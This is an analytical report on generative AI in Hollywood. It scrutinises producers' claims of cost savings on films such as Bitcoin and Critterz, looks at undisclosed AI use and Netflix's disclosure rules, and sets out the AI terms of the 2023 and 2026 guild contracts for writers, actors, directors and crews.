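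The film's producer, Ryan Kavanaugh, has given at least three figures for what it would have cost to make conventionally. In March he told TheWrap it would have cost more than $300m. In May he told a conference that the technology had cut an initial budget of $150m to $70m, according to Screen Daily. In October the figure was $200m. If the film cost $70m to make with AI, these figures imply savings of 77%, 53% and 65%, respectively.

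The three figures may describe different versions of the film. The $300m version would have been shot in about 200 locations, "from Antarctica to Antigua to Vegas", while the $150m version might have used a studio and conventional effects. Kavanaugh hasn't publicly explained the difference. He also called the $300m version "obviously unproducible", so it is a poor baseline for measuring savings. Without AI, the producers would more likely have cut most of the locations, faked some of them or dropped the project.

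Other writers found the figure hard to believe. No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* pointed out that $300m budgets normally go to superhero films and *Avatar* sequels. It doubted that anyone could verify the estimate without the script or a breakdown by a line producer, who manages a film's budget. Gizmodo noted that the stars were not the usual headliners for a film of that size.

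The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* compared the method to Disney's LED stages, where artists make the backgrounds. Comparing the grey stage with an LED stage would come much closer to measuring what AI itself saves than comparing it with a flight to Antarctica. Most of the savings over the flight come from filming indoors, which film-makers could already do with a green screen.

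The October figures also include a saving that AI may not explain. According to Фильм Про, costs apart from the leading creative talent fell from $130m to $35m, a cut of 73%. Subtracting those amounts from the totals leaves $70m for the conventional version and $35m for the actual one, so the remaining costs halved as well. Most of that money presumably goes to the writer, director, producers and stars, whom AI did not replace.

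The short shoot may explain part of the drop in talent costs. The cast was needed for only three weeks, and a star may accept less for that than for three months. Some may also have taken a share of the profits instead of a larger fee. Fees tend to rise with the size of a film, so the $200m version may have assumed more expensive talent, which would fit Gizmodo's remark about the cast. In that case, part of the saving comes from hiring cheaper stars. If the talent had cost $70m either way, the film would have cost $105m and the saving would fall from 65% to 48%.

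A high estimate of what the film would have cost to make conventionally helps Kavanaugh sell both the film and the method used to make it. The film's sales company began offering it to distributors at Cannes in May, where several buyers told Screen Daily that the price was high and that they wanted to see the finished film first. Kavanaugh also co-founded Acme AI & FX, the company behind the grey stage, and Acme had 12 projects at various stages by then.

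Acme's broader claims come from IBTimes UK's *How Ryan Kavanaugh's New Venture*, a flattering profile that relies heavily on unnamed sources. According to the profile, the company's below-the-line costs are about 20% of the traditional level and its shoots are 60% to 70% shorter. The October figures for *Bitcoin* give 27%, which is somewhat higher. If the film's 20-day shoot was 60% to 70% shorter, a traditional one would have taken 50 to 67 days, which is believable for such a large film.

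The profile's explanation accounts for only part of the savings. Acme avoids spending on locations, sets, travel and permits, which the profile puts at 20% to 30% of a normal budget. Eliminating those costs entirely would save at most 30%, even if Acme's AI work were free. The other 35 percentage points or more would have to come from the shorter shoot, a smaller crew and the unexplained fall in talent costs.

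### "Critterz"

The animated film *Critterz* is a test of how much AI can save without a live-action shoot. It grew out of a short by Chad Nelson, a creative specialist at OpenAI. AFP's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut* (2025) reported a budget of under $30m and a production time of nine months, compared with $100m to $200m and three years for a major animated feature. That is a saving of at least 70% to 85% in money and 75% in time.

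Here C is the cost of another company's film. Creative Bloq's *Will OpenAI's Critterz make or break AI filmmaking?* cites about $200m for some Pixar films and $100m for *KPop Demon Hunters*, but describes $30m as not exactly cheap for something made with AI. Vertigo Films, the British producer making *Critterz*, would have been unlikely to spend as much as Pixar whatever method it used, so Pixar's budgets may be a poor comparison. AFP also mentions *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, a 2024 AI animated feature with a budget of $405, but that is a poor comparison for *Critterz*.

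The schedule for *Critterz* has slipped. In March 2025, Vertigo's majority owner, Federation Studios, announced in *Vertigo & Native Foreign Announce AI Animated Film* (2025) that production would begin that April. Its *AI-integrated animation ‘Critterz’ in production for UK’s Vertigo Films* (2025) reported that production was under way by September, and the makers hoped for a premiere at Cannes in May 2026. Then OpenAI shut down Sora, which they had planned to use, and the film missed the festival. Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported a new target of early 2027, almost two years after the first planned start of production.

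At Cannes the producer James Richardson still described the film as a nine-month job for 15 people. He said it would otherwise have taken 300 people three years or 200 people four years, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles*. dev.ua's *The sensation did not happen* reports that the makers had finished the plot, character designs and storyboards, which they considered the hardest part, but had not chosen a replacement for Sora. The nine months must leave out some of the work and may cover only image generation, while the three years for a conventional film could include design as well.

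The staffing claim is also hard to reconcile with the budget. Three hundred people working for three years is 900 person-years, while 15 people working for nine months is about 11, or roughly one-eightieth as much. If the film costs about $30m, that is more than $2.5m for each of those 11 person-years. So either the true cost is far below $30m or the 15 exclude many of the people the film pays, such as writers and voice actors. AFP mentioned about 30 contributors sharing the profits. Richardson declined to give an exact budget while the makers were looking for distributors.

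Part of the delay came from the closure of Sora, which wasn't the makers' decision. But a production that depends on another company's model takes on that risk, and its cost estimate should include it. The low price of AI shots may also have been temporary. TNW's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* reports that Sora used about $1m of computing a day, which was too expensive for the number of people who kept using it. If OpenAI charged less than Sora cost to run, it was paying for part of its customers' savings. AI shots won't necessarily become expensive, though, because competition has since pushed some prices down, as with Google's latest video model.

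The makers of *Critterz* are also selling their method. They built a production system called Woven, which can switch between models from different companies, so the next shutdown should be less disruptive. Creamer reported in the trade publication Televisual that they were testing Woven with selected media companies and presenting the film as an "early proof point".

### The main claims compared

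Amazon's Albert Cheng said in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) that the company could make five films for what it would typically spend on one, a saving of 80% per film. It is unclear from the remark whether the five would be as long and elaborate as the one, or have equally famous casts.

| Claim | Compared with | Who gave the figures | Outside check mentioned |
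|---|---|---|---|
| *Bitcoin*, April: $70m, 77% less | Over $300m, at about 200 locations | Kavanaugh, to TheWrap | None; No Film School doubted the baseline |
| *Bitcoin*, May: $70m, 53% less | An "initial" $150m | Kavanaugh, reported by Screen Daily | None |
| *Bitcoin*, October: $70m, 65% less | $200m | Kavanaugh, reported by Фильм Про | None |
| *Critterz*: under $30m, at least 70–85% less | Major animated films at $100m–200m | The producers, reported by AFP | None; unfinished in May 2026 |
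| *Critterz*: nine months, 75% less | Three years | Richardson, reported by Landymore | None; missed its planned premiere |
| Amazon: five films for the price of one, 80% less each | Its typical spending on a film | Cheng, reported by Axios | None |
| *The Eternaut*, one building collapse: about 90% less | Conventional effects | Netflix's effects company, Eyeline | None |
| *The American Experiment*, 17 minutes: 50% less | "Other options" | Netflix's co-chief, Ted Sarandos | None |

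The claims about single scenes are the most believable, because Eyeline also makes conventional effects and knows what they cost. But savings on single scenes have the least effect on a film's total budget.

### Why cheaper shots barely change the budget

Post-production's small share of the budget limits what cheaper effects can save, and the same limit applies to any group of shots:

saving on the film = share of the budget × saving on that share

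If AI halves the cost of shots that would have taken 10% of a film's budget, the film becomes 5% cheaper. That saving is well worth having, but it won't pay for a second film.

McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*, written in late 2025, reports that studio executives expect "efficiency gains" of as much as 80% to 90% in visual effects and in making 3D objects. A gain of 80% could mean that artists need 80% fewer hours, or that they finish 80% more shots in the same time, which would cut the hours per shot by only 44%.

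If the executives mean the larger cut and effects costs fall by 90%, a drama that spends 5% of its budget on effects would save 4.5% of that budget, while a fantasy film that spends 30% would save 27%. McKinsey puts pre-production and post-production together at about half of all production spending, much more than the 7% to 13% that Stephen Follows found for post-production alone. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different categories, but anyone using McKinsey's share will forecast much larger savings.

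Cheaper effects alone could not produce the 65% saving that Kavanaugh claims for *Bitcoin*. Even if AI cut the cost of some work by 90%, that work would have to make up 72% of the budget to lower the total by 65%. Only the shoot is normally that large, which is why Acme replaces locations and sets instead of just making effects cheaper. Jon Erwin's *Moses* likewise saved on more than effects, using AI to avoid months of preparation.

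Time savings can shrink in a similar way. If AI halves the work on a battle scene, the series is finished earlier only if the rest of the production was waiting for that scene. *Bitcoin* took 20 days to shoot, but Scholl began designing the sets in October 2025, and 30 weeks of post-production after a March shoot would last into the autumn of 2026. The whole process would take about a year, which is not unusually fast. Lori McCreary, who runs the production company Revelations Entertainment, made a more modest claim at the May conference. According to Screen Daily, she said that AI can take days off a project's development, and that this helps her get more projects approved.

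### Shots that would otherwise have been cut

Supporters of AI can reply that its purpose is to let productions afford scenes they would otherwise have to cut, such as the building collapse in *The Eternaut*, rather than to shrink budgets. Jed Weintrob, whose company 30 Ninjas worked on *Bitcoin*, similarly argues that the film's world would have been practically impossible to pay for without AI, Фильм Про reports.

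This is a good argument for AI, but it changes what "saving" means. Suppose a scene costs $100,000 with AI and would have cost $1m with conventional effects, and the production would have left it out if AI had not been available. The production saved $900,000 compared with conventional effects, but its budget rose by $100,000 to pay for a scene it would not otherwise have had.

Cheaper effects don't necessarily mean that studios will spend less. McKinsey quotes a studio executive who says "the movie doesn't get cheaper—it looks better", because studios put the savings into quality. Netflix's rising spending on programmes is consistent with that, although the increase could have many other causes. Cheng's five films for the price of one would also leave Amazon's total spending unchanged. It would probably be more honest to report what the money bought, such as a collapsing building for $100,000,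 and let viewers decide whether it improved the episode.

### How to measure a saving

A production could make its claims much more convincing by estimating C before it chose a method. It could ask several effects companies to price the same list of shots with and without generative AI, then publish the bids next to the final bill. A bid is still an estimate, but the bidder has a reason to be realistic because it may have to do the work at that price.

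For small jobs, researchers could measure C directly. They could ask two groups of artists to cut out the actors in the same 50 shots, and let only one group use the AI tool. The hours counted would have to include time spent correcting the tool's mistakes, and someone who didn't know which group had produced each version would need to judge the quality. Without that last step, the tool could appear to save time because its users accepted worse outlines.

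Whole productions are harder to compare. A returning series is the best candidate, because it keeps much of the same cast, crew and style. Erwin's *House of David* used far more AI in its second season than in its first, but some of the filming also moved to another country between the seasons. Any difference in cost per episode could therefore be due to the move as well as to AI.

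## How much AI use goes undisclosed?

Outsiders can check a claimed saving only if the production discloses that it used AI, and many probably don't. Calculating the undisclosed share would require knowing how many films used AI and how many of their makers said so. In the available reporting, Netflix is the only studio with a company-wide figure for AI use. It told investors in July that about 300 of its titles had used AI, but named only three. On that narrow measure, it left about 99% unidentified, though film-makers have since talked about a few more.

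### "The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth"

The latest dispute over disclosure concerns a Netflix film set in 1977, directed by David Fincher, written by Quentin Tarantino and starring Brad Pitt. Strange (2026) reports in *Did David Fincher's AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint* that when the trailers came out, months before the film, reviewers and fans searched them frame by frame for AI. On 21 November, Yee (2026) reported in *David Fincher Says He's No 'Luddite' When It Comes to AI* that Fincher was open to the technology.

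Fincher has since described much of what he did in interviews. He used AI to make a wig move like real hair in the wind, to add dialogue and to change the actors' lips to match it. The lead actors weren't available for one beach scene, so the crew filmed the background without them, scanned their bodies, captured how they walk and added them later. Fincher says he did not alter performances, because "the behavior is sacred".

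Viewers were right that the film used AI, but in general they are poor at detecting it. Landymore (2026) reports in *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* that Patrick Tomasso, a film-maker and critic, called it some of the most blatant AI use he had ever seen in a studio film. Strange watched the same film without trying to spot the AI and can't remember losing immersion because of it. Fincher talks of "fixing things you may never be aware of". All three could be right, because people notice the AI shots that went wrong but can't count the ones that went well.

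Viewers also wrongly label ordinary flaws as AI, and Strange points out that films are full of such flaws. The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* names *Ink*, *Animals* and *14th* as earlier Netflix films that faced similar accusations. Ben Affleck has admitted using AI on *Animals*, but accusations alone don't establish whether the other two used it.

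### What insiders say

Several people who know the industry well believe that hidden use is common. In The Economist, Peter Woodbridge described the studios' attitude as "don't ask, don't tell". Janice Min, who runs the company behind the trade publication The Ankler and used to edit the Hollywood Reporter, told Business Insider in early 2026 that "everyone's lying just a little bit", as quoted in Landymore's *Hollywood Is Lying to Everyone About How Much AI They're Using*. She thinks studios use more AI than they admit, technology companies exaggerate what their products can do, and creative people falsely deny using AI.

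Min also said "with some certainty" that every best-picture nominee that year had used AI in its production. Landymore replied that "AI" could include tools much older than ChatGPT. Min is almost certainly right if noise removal counts, but then the claim is not very interesting. It would be remarkable if every nominee had used generative AI, but she offered no evidence of that.

Shapiro (2025) had made a similar case a year earlier in New York magazine. *Everyone Is Already Using AI (And Hiding It)* reported that nearly 100 AI studios were operating in Hollywood and that generative video might be more embedded there than people realized. The number of new companies suggests that investors and founders expect business, but it doesn't show how many film studios had hired them.

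Matt Belloni, a founding partner of the news company Puck who has covered Hollywood for decades, told WIRED in August 2026 that animation companies are already automating some work and eliminating jobs. He also admitted that he barely knew Affleck had an AI company until Affleck sold it to Netflix. If a reporter with Belloni's contacts can nearly miss a company, a few generated shots inside a film should be easy to keep quiet, although start-ups often work in private for reasons other than shame.

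None of these four impressions is backed by a count of films. They are not fully independent, since people in a small industry hear the same gossip. Woodbridge's book and The Ankler's newsletter Reel AI also give him and Min, respectively, some interest in the subject seeming important. Still, all four suggest that disclosed cases understate how much AI is used.

The sceptics also have a reasonable case. Landymore doubts that most screenwriters rely on chatbots, since artists are among AI's fiercest opponents. He also warns against judging the technology by its demonstrations. The viral clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop alarmed a Marvel screenwriter, but it was made by digitally disguising two real people filmed in front of a green screen. The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies* reports no sign that AI is rescuing Hollywood, and says the productions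 known for using it mostly attract complaints.

Early in 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that much generated imagery had reached cinema or television screens, because few productions had described any. Netflix's total and Fincher's interviews have since weakened that argument but not refuted it, because neither includes the number of minutes of generated footage in a typical film. In *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn't on Screen* (Lai, 2026), a Google Cloud executive argues that AI is best used to speed up work, not to replace creative vision. Google benefits from this view because it sells such services, but the view fits the evidence from script reading and storyboards.

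### What the studios were hiring for

Job advertisements can provide evidence of AI use that people don't admit to. On 26 July 2026 the Los Angeles Times published *Hollywood's AI hiring is real*, an analysis of vacancies at Disney, Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros., Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM. Its reporters used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build the software that collected the listings, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. About 30 of the approximately 250 jobs open in late June, or roughly 12%, were connected to AI.

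The studios wanted quite different things, as TechFeed and Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies* describe:

| Company | AI-related work in the advertisements |
|---|---|
| Disney | Graphics research for Pixar and Disney films, new effects methods at Industrial Light & Magic, sound and voice models at Skywalker Sound, and three jobs in content security |
| Netflix | A "Manager, Generative Workflows" to bring AI into its American and Canadian films |
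| Amazon | An executive to spread AI tools across production, plus automation and content classification |
| Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony | Marketing, distribution and audience analysis |

The job Netflix advertised had not existed a year earlier. In the advertisement, Netflix complained that the industry had plenty of plans for generative AI but few methods that crews had tested in real productions. This was more candid than most public statements about the technology, perhaps because Netflix was addressing specialists who would have recognized exaggeration.

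None of the jobs involved building AI to write scripts or create actors. That fits with the confidential briefings that studios give SAG-AFTRA twice a year. TechFeed reports that the union had no evidence that studios were using generative AI to produce performances. Whether the beach scene in *Cliff Booth* counts as such a use depends on how "performance" is defined, since software put the actors on the beach but Fincher had captured their own way of walking.

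The count is better evidence than anyone's impression, but it measures hiring plans rather than films. Semafor's summary, that it covers more than 10% of "Hollywood job adverts", is too broad, because productions hire most of their crew for one job at a time and much effects work goes to outside companies. Neither kind of work would show up fully on seven studios' careers pages. Some of the 30 or so jobs had nothing to do with making films, and Disney's content-security staff would partly be protecting its characters from other people's AI. There is no count from June 2025 for comparison. The advertisements do show that Disney, Netflix and Amazon are building permanent teams for creative work, which they would be unlikely to do for an occasional experiment.

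### Reasons to say less, or more

Studios risk a backlash from the public and the unions if they use AI, and from investors if they fall behind. Belloni told WIRED that A24's fans disliked its deal with Google, and that studios also worry about offending directors. He thinks *The Odyssey* succeeded partly because audiences believed that Christopher Nolan had filmed something real, including the dolphins that happened to swim past the boat. A studio that can market a film as real has little reason to publicize its AI-generated shots.

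Lawsuits give studios another reason for caution. Disney and Universal are suing the image generator Midjourney, whose lawyers are demanding that the studios disclose how they use AI, according to WIRED. Anything a studio says in public could help the other side. The demand may also produce the most detailed record yet of studio AI use, though documents exchanged in a lawsuit do not automatically become public.

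Yoland Yan, co-founder of ComfyUI, which helps studios combine AI tools, told the Los Angeles Times that plenty of studios hire for AI "but never talk about it in public". Yan is in a good position to know but, like others who sell AI tools, benefits if hesitant studios think their rivals have already started. Effects companies have a reason to hide their AI use, because if a contractor charges a fixed price per shot and AI halves the hours, a client who finds out may ask for a discount.

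Artists mostly have reasons to keep quiet about using AI. The actor Natasha Lyonne drew a furious response when she announced a film that would use "ethical" AI, Quartz recounts, and the editor of *The Brutalist* caused a row by openly discussing the use of AI on a few vowels. The Los Angeles Times quoted a comparison with cosmetic surgery, which everyone knows about and few admit to. George Lucas can praise AI freely because he doesn't need anyone to hire him, but a young storyboard artist who does the same may lose work. People who sell AI film-making, such as Jon Erwin, have a reason to publicize their use of it, so the known examples probably overrepresent productions whose makers are proud of the technology.

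### What Netflix asks its partners

Netflix's 2025 guidance on generative AI is the clearest public example of a studio's internal disclosure rules. According to *Netflix wants its partners to follow these rules when using gen AI*, the guidance followed a row over *What Jennifer Did*, a 2024 true-crime documentary that seemed to use AI-generated images in place of real archive photographs. BGR's *Netflix Welcomes AI In Its Originals* reports that production partners should tell Netflix about any AI they use, however small the job.

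They then check the planned use against five principles, which TVBEurope sets out:

1. The output does not copy recognisable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
2. The tools do not store, reuse or train on the production's material.
3. Where possible, the tools run in a secure company environment.
4. The generated material is temporary and will not be in the finished programme.
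5. AI does not replace or create performances, or do union-covered work, without consent.

A partner who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of the five principles has to ask Netflix before going ahead, and may need written approval, according to the text quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). A designer who makes rough concept art with a secure tool can probably pass all five. An effects artist who generates a patch of wall to hide a microphone fails the fourth, because the patch will be on screen. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* lists uses that need written approval in advance, including any generated material in the final product and changes to a character or performance.

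Netflix also tells partners to avoid fabricated content that viewers could mistake for real events, the rule most obviously meant to prevent another *What Jennifer Did*. Viewers are less likely to make that mistake with an eighteenth-century battle in *The American Experiment* than with a snapshot of a living suspect.

The system depends on freelancers to report their AI use to the effects company, which has to tell the production, which has to tell Netflix. Mark Lezama, a copyright lawyer at Knobbe Martens, said that the guidance would work only as well as partners complied with it. Netflix could not easily detect, for example, that someone had pasted a confidential script into a personal chatbot account. Even if everyone complies, the principles do not require anyone to tell the audience.

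### Awards bodies and European law

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, could insist on fuller disclosure because producers badly want its prizes. Min complained in early 2026 that the Academy had a "don't ask, don't tell" policy of its own. It has excluded synthetic performers from its awards, but that rule does not require producers to tell voters or viewers how a film was made. Writers and actors have separate contractual rights to information, and applicants for American copyright have to disclose some AI material, but neither requirement extends to notifying viewers.

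The European Union's AI Act comes closest to doing that. Article 50 requires anyone who uses AI to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition doesn't depend on consent, so a convincing digital Brad Pitt on a beach could qualify even though Pitt agreed to it. A synthetic performer might not qualify if it doesn't resemble an existing person.

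The rule is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Their makers need only disclose that such content exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A line in the credits or on a streaming service's information page might be enough, and the beach scene wouldn't need a label over it. The notice needn't list the shots or name the software.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 50 to apply, two days before The Economist's article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving the makers of existing generators more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not propose delaying the separate duty to disclose deepfakes. The Act can also apply to companies outside Europe if the AI's output is used in Europe, so it should cover many Hollywood films. It is less clear who has to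 make the disclosure when an American effects company makes the shot, a producer puts it in a film and a European distributor buys the result. The duty falls on whoever used the AI system, which may not include a distributor that only bought the finished film.

### What a viewer can find out

Viewers who read several interviews about *Cliff Booth* can learn that Fincher used AI on hair, dialogue, lips and the beach scene, but they won't find a complete list of the shots that used it. For *Animals*, they can learn little more than Affleck's admission that he used AI for lots of things. Viewers of Netflix's other AI titles may find nothing, and so would not know that those titles used AI.

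If a film's credits don't mention AI, that is no evidence either way about whether it was used. A statement in the credits that the film used no generative AI is more informative, but it depends on what the filmmakers knew about their contractors' work. The best accounts often come from specialists talking to each other. TechFeed reports that Netflix's Girish Balakrishnan said at a film festival run by the AI company Runway that *Glory* had used AI for establishing shots in its fight scenes. Netflix's letter to shareholders had left out that detail.

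## What do the union contracts allow?

Audiences have little right to know which shots used AI, but the guilds have negotiated some rights to information for their members and some limits on how studios use AI. These limits depend heavily on whose work the software is doing, and they bind only the companies that have signed the contracts.

### The strikes of 2023

The writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. The actors joined them on 14 July and were on strike for 118 days (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). The strikes overlapped for 75 days, so together they lasted 191 days (TheWrap, *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*). Both unions wanted better pay from streaming, but AI was one of the hardest issues to settle.

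The writers wanted the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text would not count as source material, and that nobody would train AI on members' work. The source material rule matters because a writer who adapts existing material can earn less and get a smaller credit than one who writes an original script. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about new technology instead.

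Actors were angriest about body scans. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios had proposed to scan extras, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The AMPTP, which bargains for the studios, denied this and said its proposal limited the use of each scan to the film the extra was hired for.

The directors reached a deal on 3 June 2023 without a strike. In it, both sides confirmed that AI is not a person and cannot replace the duties of DGA members, according to Hey SoCal's *Directors Guild members ratify 3-year agreement with producers* (2023). The deal was the first Hollywood union contract with terms on AI. The DGA (2023) reported that 87% of voters approved it, on a turnout of 41%.

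### What writers and actors won in 2023

Under the writers' 2023 agreement, AI cannot be a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and similar work. A studio must disclose when material it gives a writer is AI-generated. It cannot require writers to use AI, but they may use it if the studio agrees. The guild got much less than it had asked for on AI training. It reserved the right to argue that training on members' scripts breaks the contract or the law, but the studios did not concede that it does.

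SAG-AFTRA's agreement divides digital replicas into two kinds. A studio makes an "employment-based" replica with the actor's help, usually by scanning the actor during a job. The actor has to agree to a reasonably specific description of how the studio will use the replica, and earns normal pay for the time spent being scanned. If the studio then uses the replica in the same film for scenes the actor would otherwise have played, it pays the actor for the days the actor would have worked.

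An "independently created" replica is made from existing pictures and recordings, so the actor doesn't have to be present. The studio still needs the actor's consent, but under the 2023 terms the studio and the actor could agree on any price. To use a synthetic performer, which is not a copy of anyone, the studio only had to notify the union and bargain over the plan.

### Crews and animators in 2024

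Crews and animators negotiated a year later, and their AI terms are weaker. Under IATSE's 2024 agreement, a studio can require crew members to use AI, though the work they do with it remains union work. The main safeguard is that a studio can't require employees to write prompts in a way that displaces another employee the contract covers. This helps a set designer whose boss asks for prompts that would make a colleague unnecessary, but it does much less for designers the studio never hired because a smaller team could do the job.

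Under the Animation Guild's contract, a studio has to tell animation workers when it will require them to use generative AI. Workers can ask for a meeting to suggest alternatives, but the studio makes the final decision. Three members of the guild's negotiating committee, including Mike Rianda, the director of *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, publicly opposed the deal because of its AI terms. About three-quarters of voters approved it in December 2024.

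Both agreements run until 31 July 2027, so neither union has bargained again since the large improvements in video models of 2025 and 2026.

### Three new contracts in 2026

The other three contracts expired in the spring and summer of 2026. Each guild reached a new deal without a strike, and all three are now in force.

The writers settled first, on 4 April, after only weeks of talks. Fortune (2026) called the agreement a surprise and contrasted it with the bitter negotiations of 2023. The WGA (2026) announced that members had ratified it on 24 April by 4,282 votes to 456. It runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030.

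The actors had started negotiating earlier but finished later. Their talks began on 9 February, broke off in mid-March and ended in a tentative deal on 2 May, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that 91.42% voted in favour, on a turnout of 19.25%. The new contract began on 1 July.

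Turnout for that vote was half what it was in 2023, when 38% of eligible members voted and 78% of those voters approved the actors' contract. The share of all eligible members who voted yes therefore fell from about 30% to 18%, so the vote was less enthusiastic than it looks. A low turnout can mean that members were content to let the deal pass, or that they didn't think their vote would change much.

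The directors reached their deal on 9 June. The DGA (2026) announced on 26 June that members had ratified it "overwhelmingly", but did not publish a count. The guild's president, Christopher Nolan, is a critic of AI. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA’s board backs tentative contract with major studios*, published before the vote.

All three contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios mainly wanted a longer period without strikes, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, and they paid for it largely through health plans. The writers' health fund alone should gain at least $321m, including $280m of new money from the companies, according to the guild's summary of the deal (WGA, 2026). The summary covers AI in one short paragraph.

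### Replicas and synthetic performers since July

SAG-AFTRA's contract changed the most. The fullest public account of the changes is the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), written for actors' agents before the vote.

Several of the new terms close gaps that better software had opened. A studio can now build a replica of an actor from the footage it shot for the film, without scanning anybody, so the contract gives these "no scan" replicas the same protection as scanned ones. Studios can alter an actor's work digitally without asking again, provided they stay within how it was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The contract now counts only a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene. Before this change, a producer might have argued that a script written after the shoot still counted.

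This could matter on a film like *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, for which David Fincher used AI to add dialogue and change the actors' lips. His actors may have been happy with the new lines, but under the 2026 wording a studio would struggle to claim that it didn't need to ask them.

For films that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027, the contract requires studios to get an actor's consent before using the actor's replica to perform in another language. Until now, they did not need it. Studios also cannot use a replica to get round a strike if the actor could have refused the work, or show a child's replica nude or in a simulated sex scene. A studio that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same rules in writing. A useful protection outside the AI terms lets producers use audition recordings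 only for casting, which should keep thousands of home-made tapes out of other uses.

The rules on synthetic performers drew the most attention, because of the uproar over Tilly Norwood in 2025. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also state that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that this narrows the exception considerably, because a replica can do almost anything a synthetic can, and using a replica means paying a real actor.

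The contract does not define "significant additional value". If saving money counted, the exception would be very broad, because a synthetic performer will often be cheaper than a star. The union can point out that the value has to be to the motion picture, which suggests something viewers would see on the screen. An arbitrator may eventually have to decide.

The definition of a synthetic is more precise, but it leaves a gap. The character must be made with generative AI, fill a role for which no human has been hired, and give the clear impression of being a real performer. It must not be recognisable as any particular actor or be voiced by a human. A character with a generated face and body but an actor's voice would therefore seem to fall outside the definition. This is sensible, since the union would not want to treat every computer-made character with a human voice as a threat, but it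 could also reduce an actor's work on a leading role to a few days of voice recording.

### Training and directors' rights

The guilds obtained very similar terms on AI training. Under the WGA's (2026) memorandum of agreement, a studio has to notify the guild in writing if it licenses members' scripts to train a generative AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". It cannot veto the licence, and the studio doesn't have to pay writers anything.

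The duty also applies only if the licence goes to an outside company and brings the studio some payment, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. It would not cover Netflix using InterPositive, which it owns, to train a small model on a production's own footage, or a technology company building a private model for one studio's internal use. The clause therefore mainly covers deals with companies that sell video generators to everyone, and leaves out the kinds of training most useful for making films.

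The guilds wanted more than that, but the studios refused to share revenue from public AI models, such as the one Disney had planned with OpenAI, according to TheWrap. The studios argued that licensing did not yet bring in reliable income and that they didn't want to negotiate over hypothetical deals. That fairly describes the market after Disney's deal collapsed, but the contracts last until 2030, and licensing may be worth a lot by then.

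The directors gained more say over individual films. Studios have to tell a director during hiring whether and how they plan to use AI, and the director has control over AI-generated footage. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) states the principle as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. It also says that an employer cannot use generative AI in a film's creative elements without consulting the director. But the studio only has to consult, so it could go ahead over the director's objections.

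The directors' contract also requires employers to pay for a programme that trains members to use AI. The training should be running by the end of 2026, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*.

| Subject | Terms before 2026 | Terms now |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | AI cannot be a writer; studios must disclose AI material and cannot make writers use AI | Unchanged |
| Training on members' work | The WGA reserved the right to object | Writers, actors and directors get notice of some licences and can request talks |
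| Replicas made during a job | Consent and pay, if the actor took part, for example in a scan | The same, even without a scan |
| Replicas made from existing material | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the minimum daily rate, and residuals |
| Dubbing with a replica | No consent needed | Consent, for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Notice, bargaining and proof of "significant additional value" |
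| Directing | AI cannot replace members' duties | The same, plus control of AI footage and disclosure during hiring |
| Crews and animators | The 2024 terms: limits on prompts that displace colleagues; notice and consultation for animators | Unchanged until July 2027 |

### A crowd, a scene, a dead actor and a palace

For the series *The Old Stories: Moses*, Jon Erwin filmed 20 extras in Pharaoh's palace and used AI to add hundreds more. If an American studio did the same under SAG-AFTRA's contract and the software copied the 20 extras, the copies would be replicas, and the extras would have to consent. The studio also could not use replicas to avoid hiring the number of union extras the contract requires.

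If the software invented the faces, the rules on synthetics might apply, but the studio would have good arguments that they don't. A blurred figure at the back of a hall hardly creates a "clear impression" of a real performer. The studio could also argue that it would never have hired hundreds of extras, so no human would otherwise have played those parts. An invented courtier who bows to Pharaoh in close-up would be much harder to defend. *Brasil 70*, which has Netflix's best-documented AI crowds, is a Brazilian production, so it is probably outside these rules.

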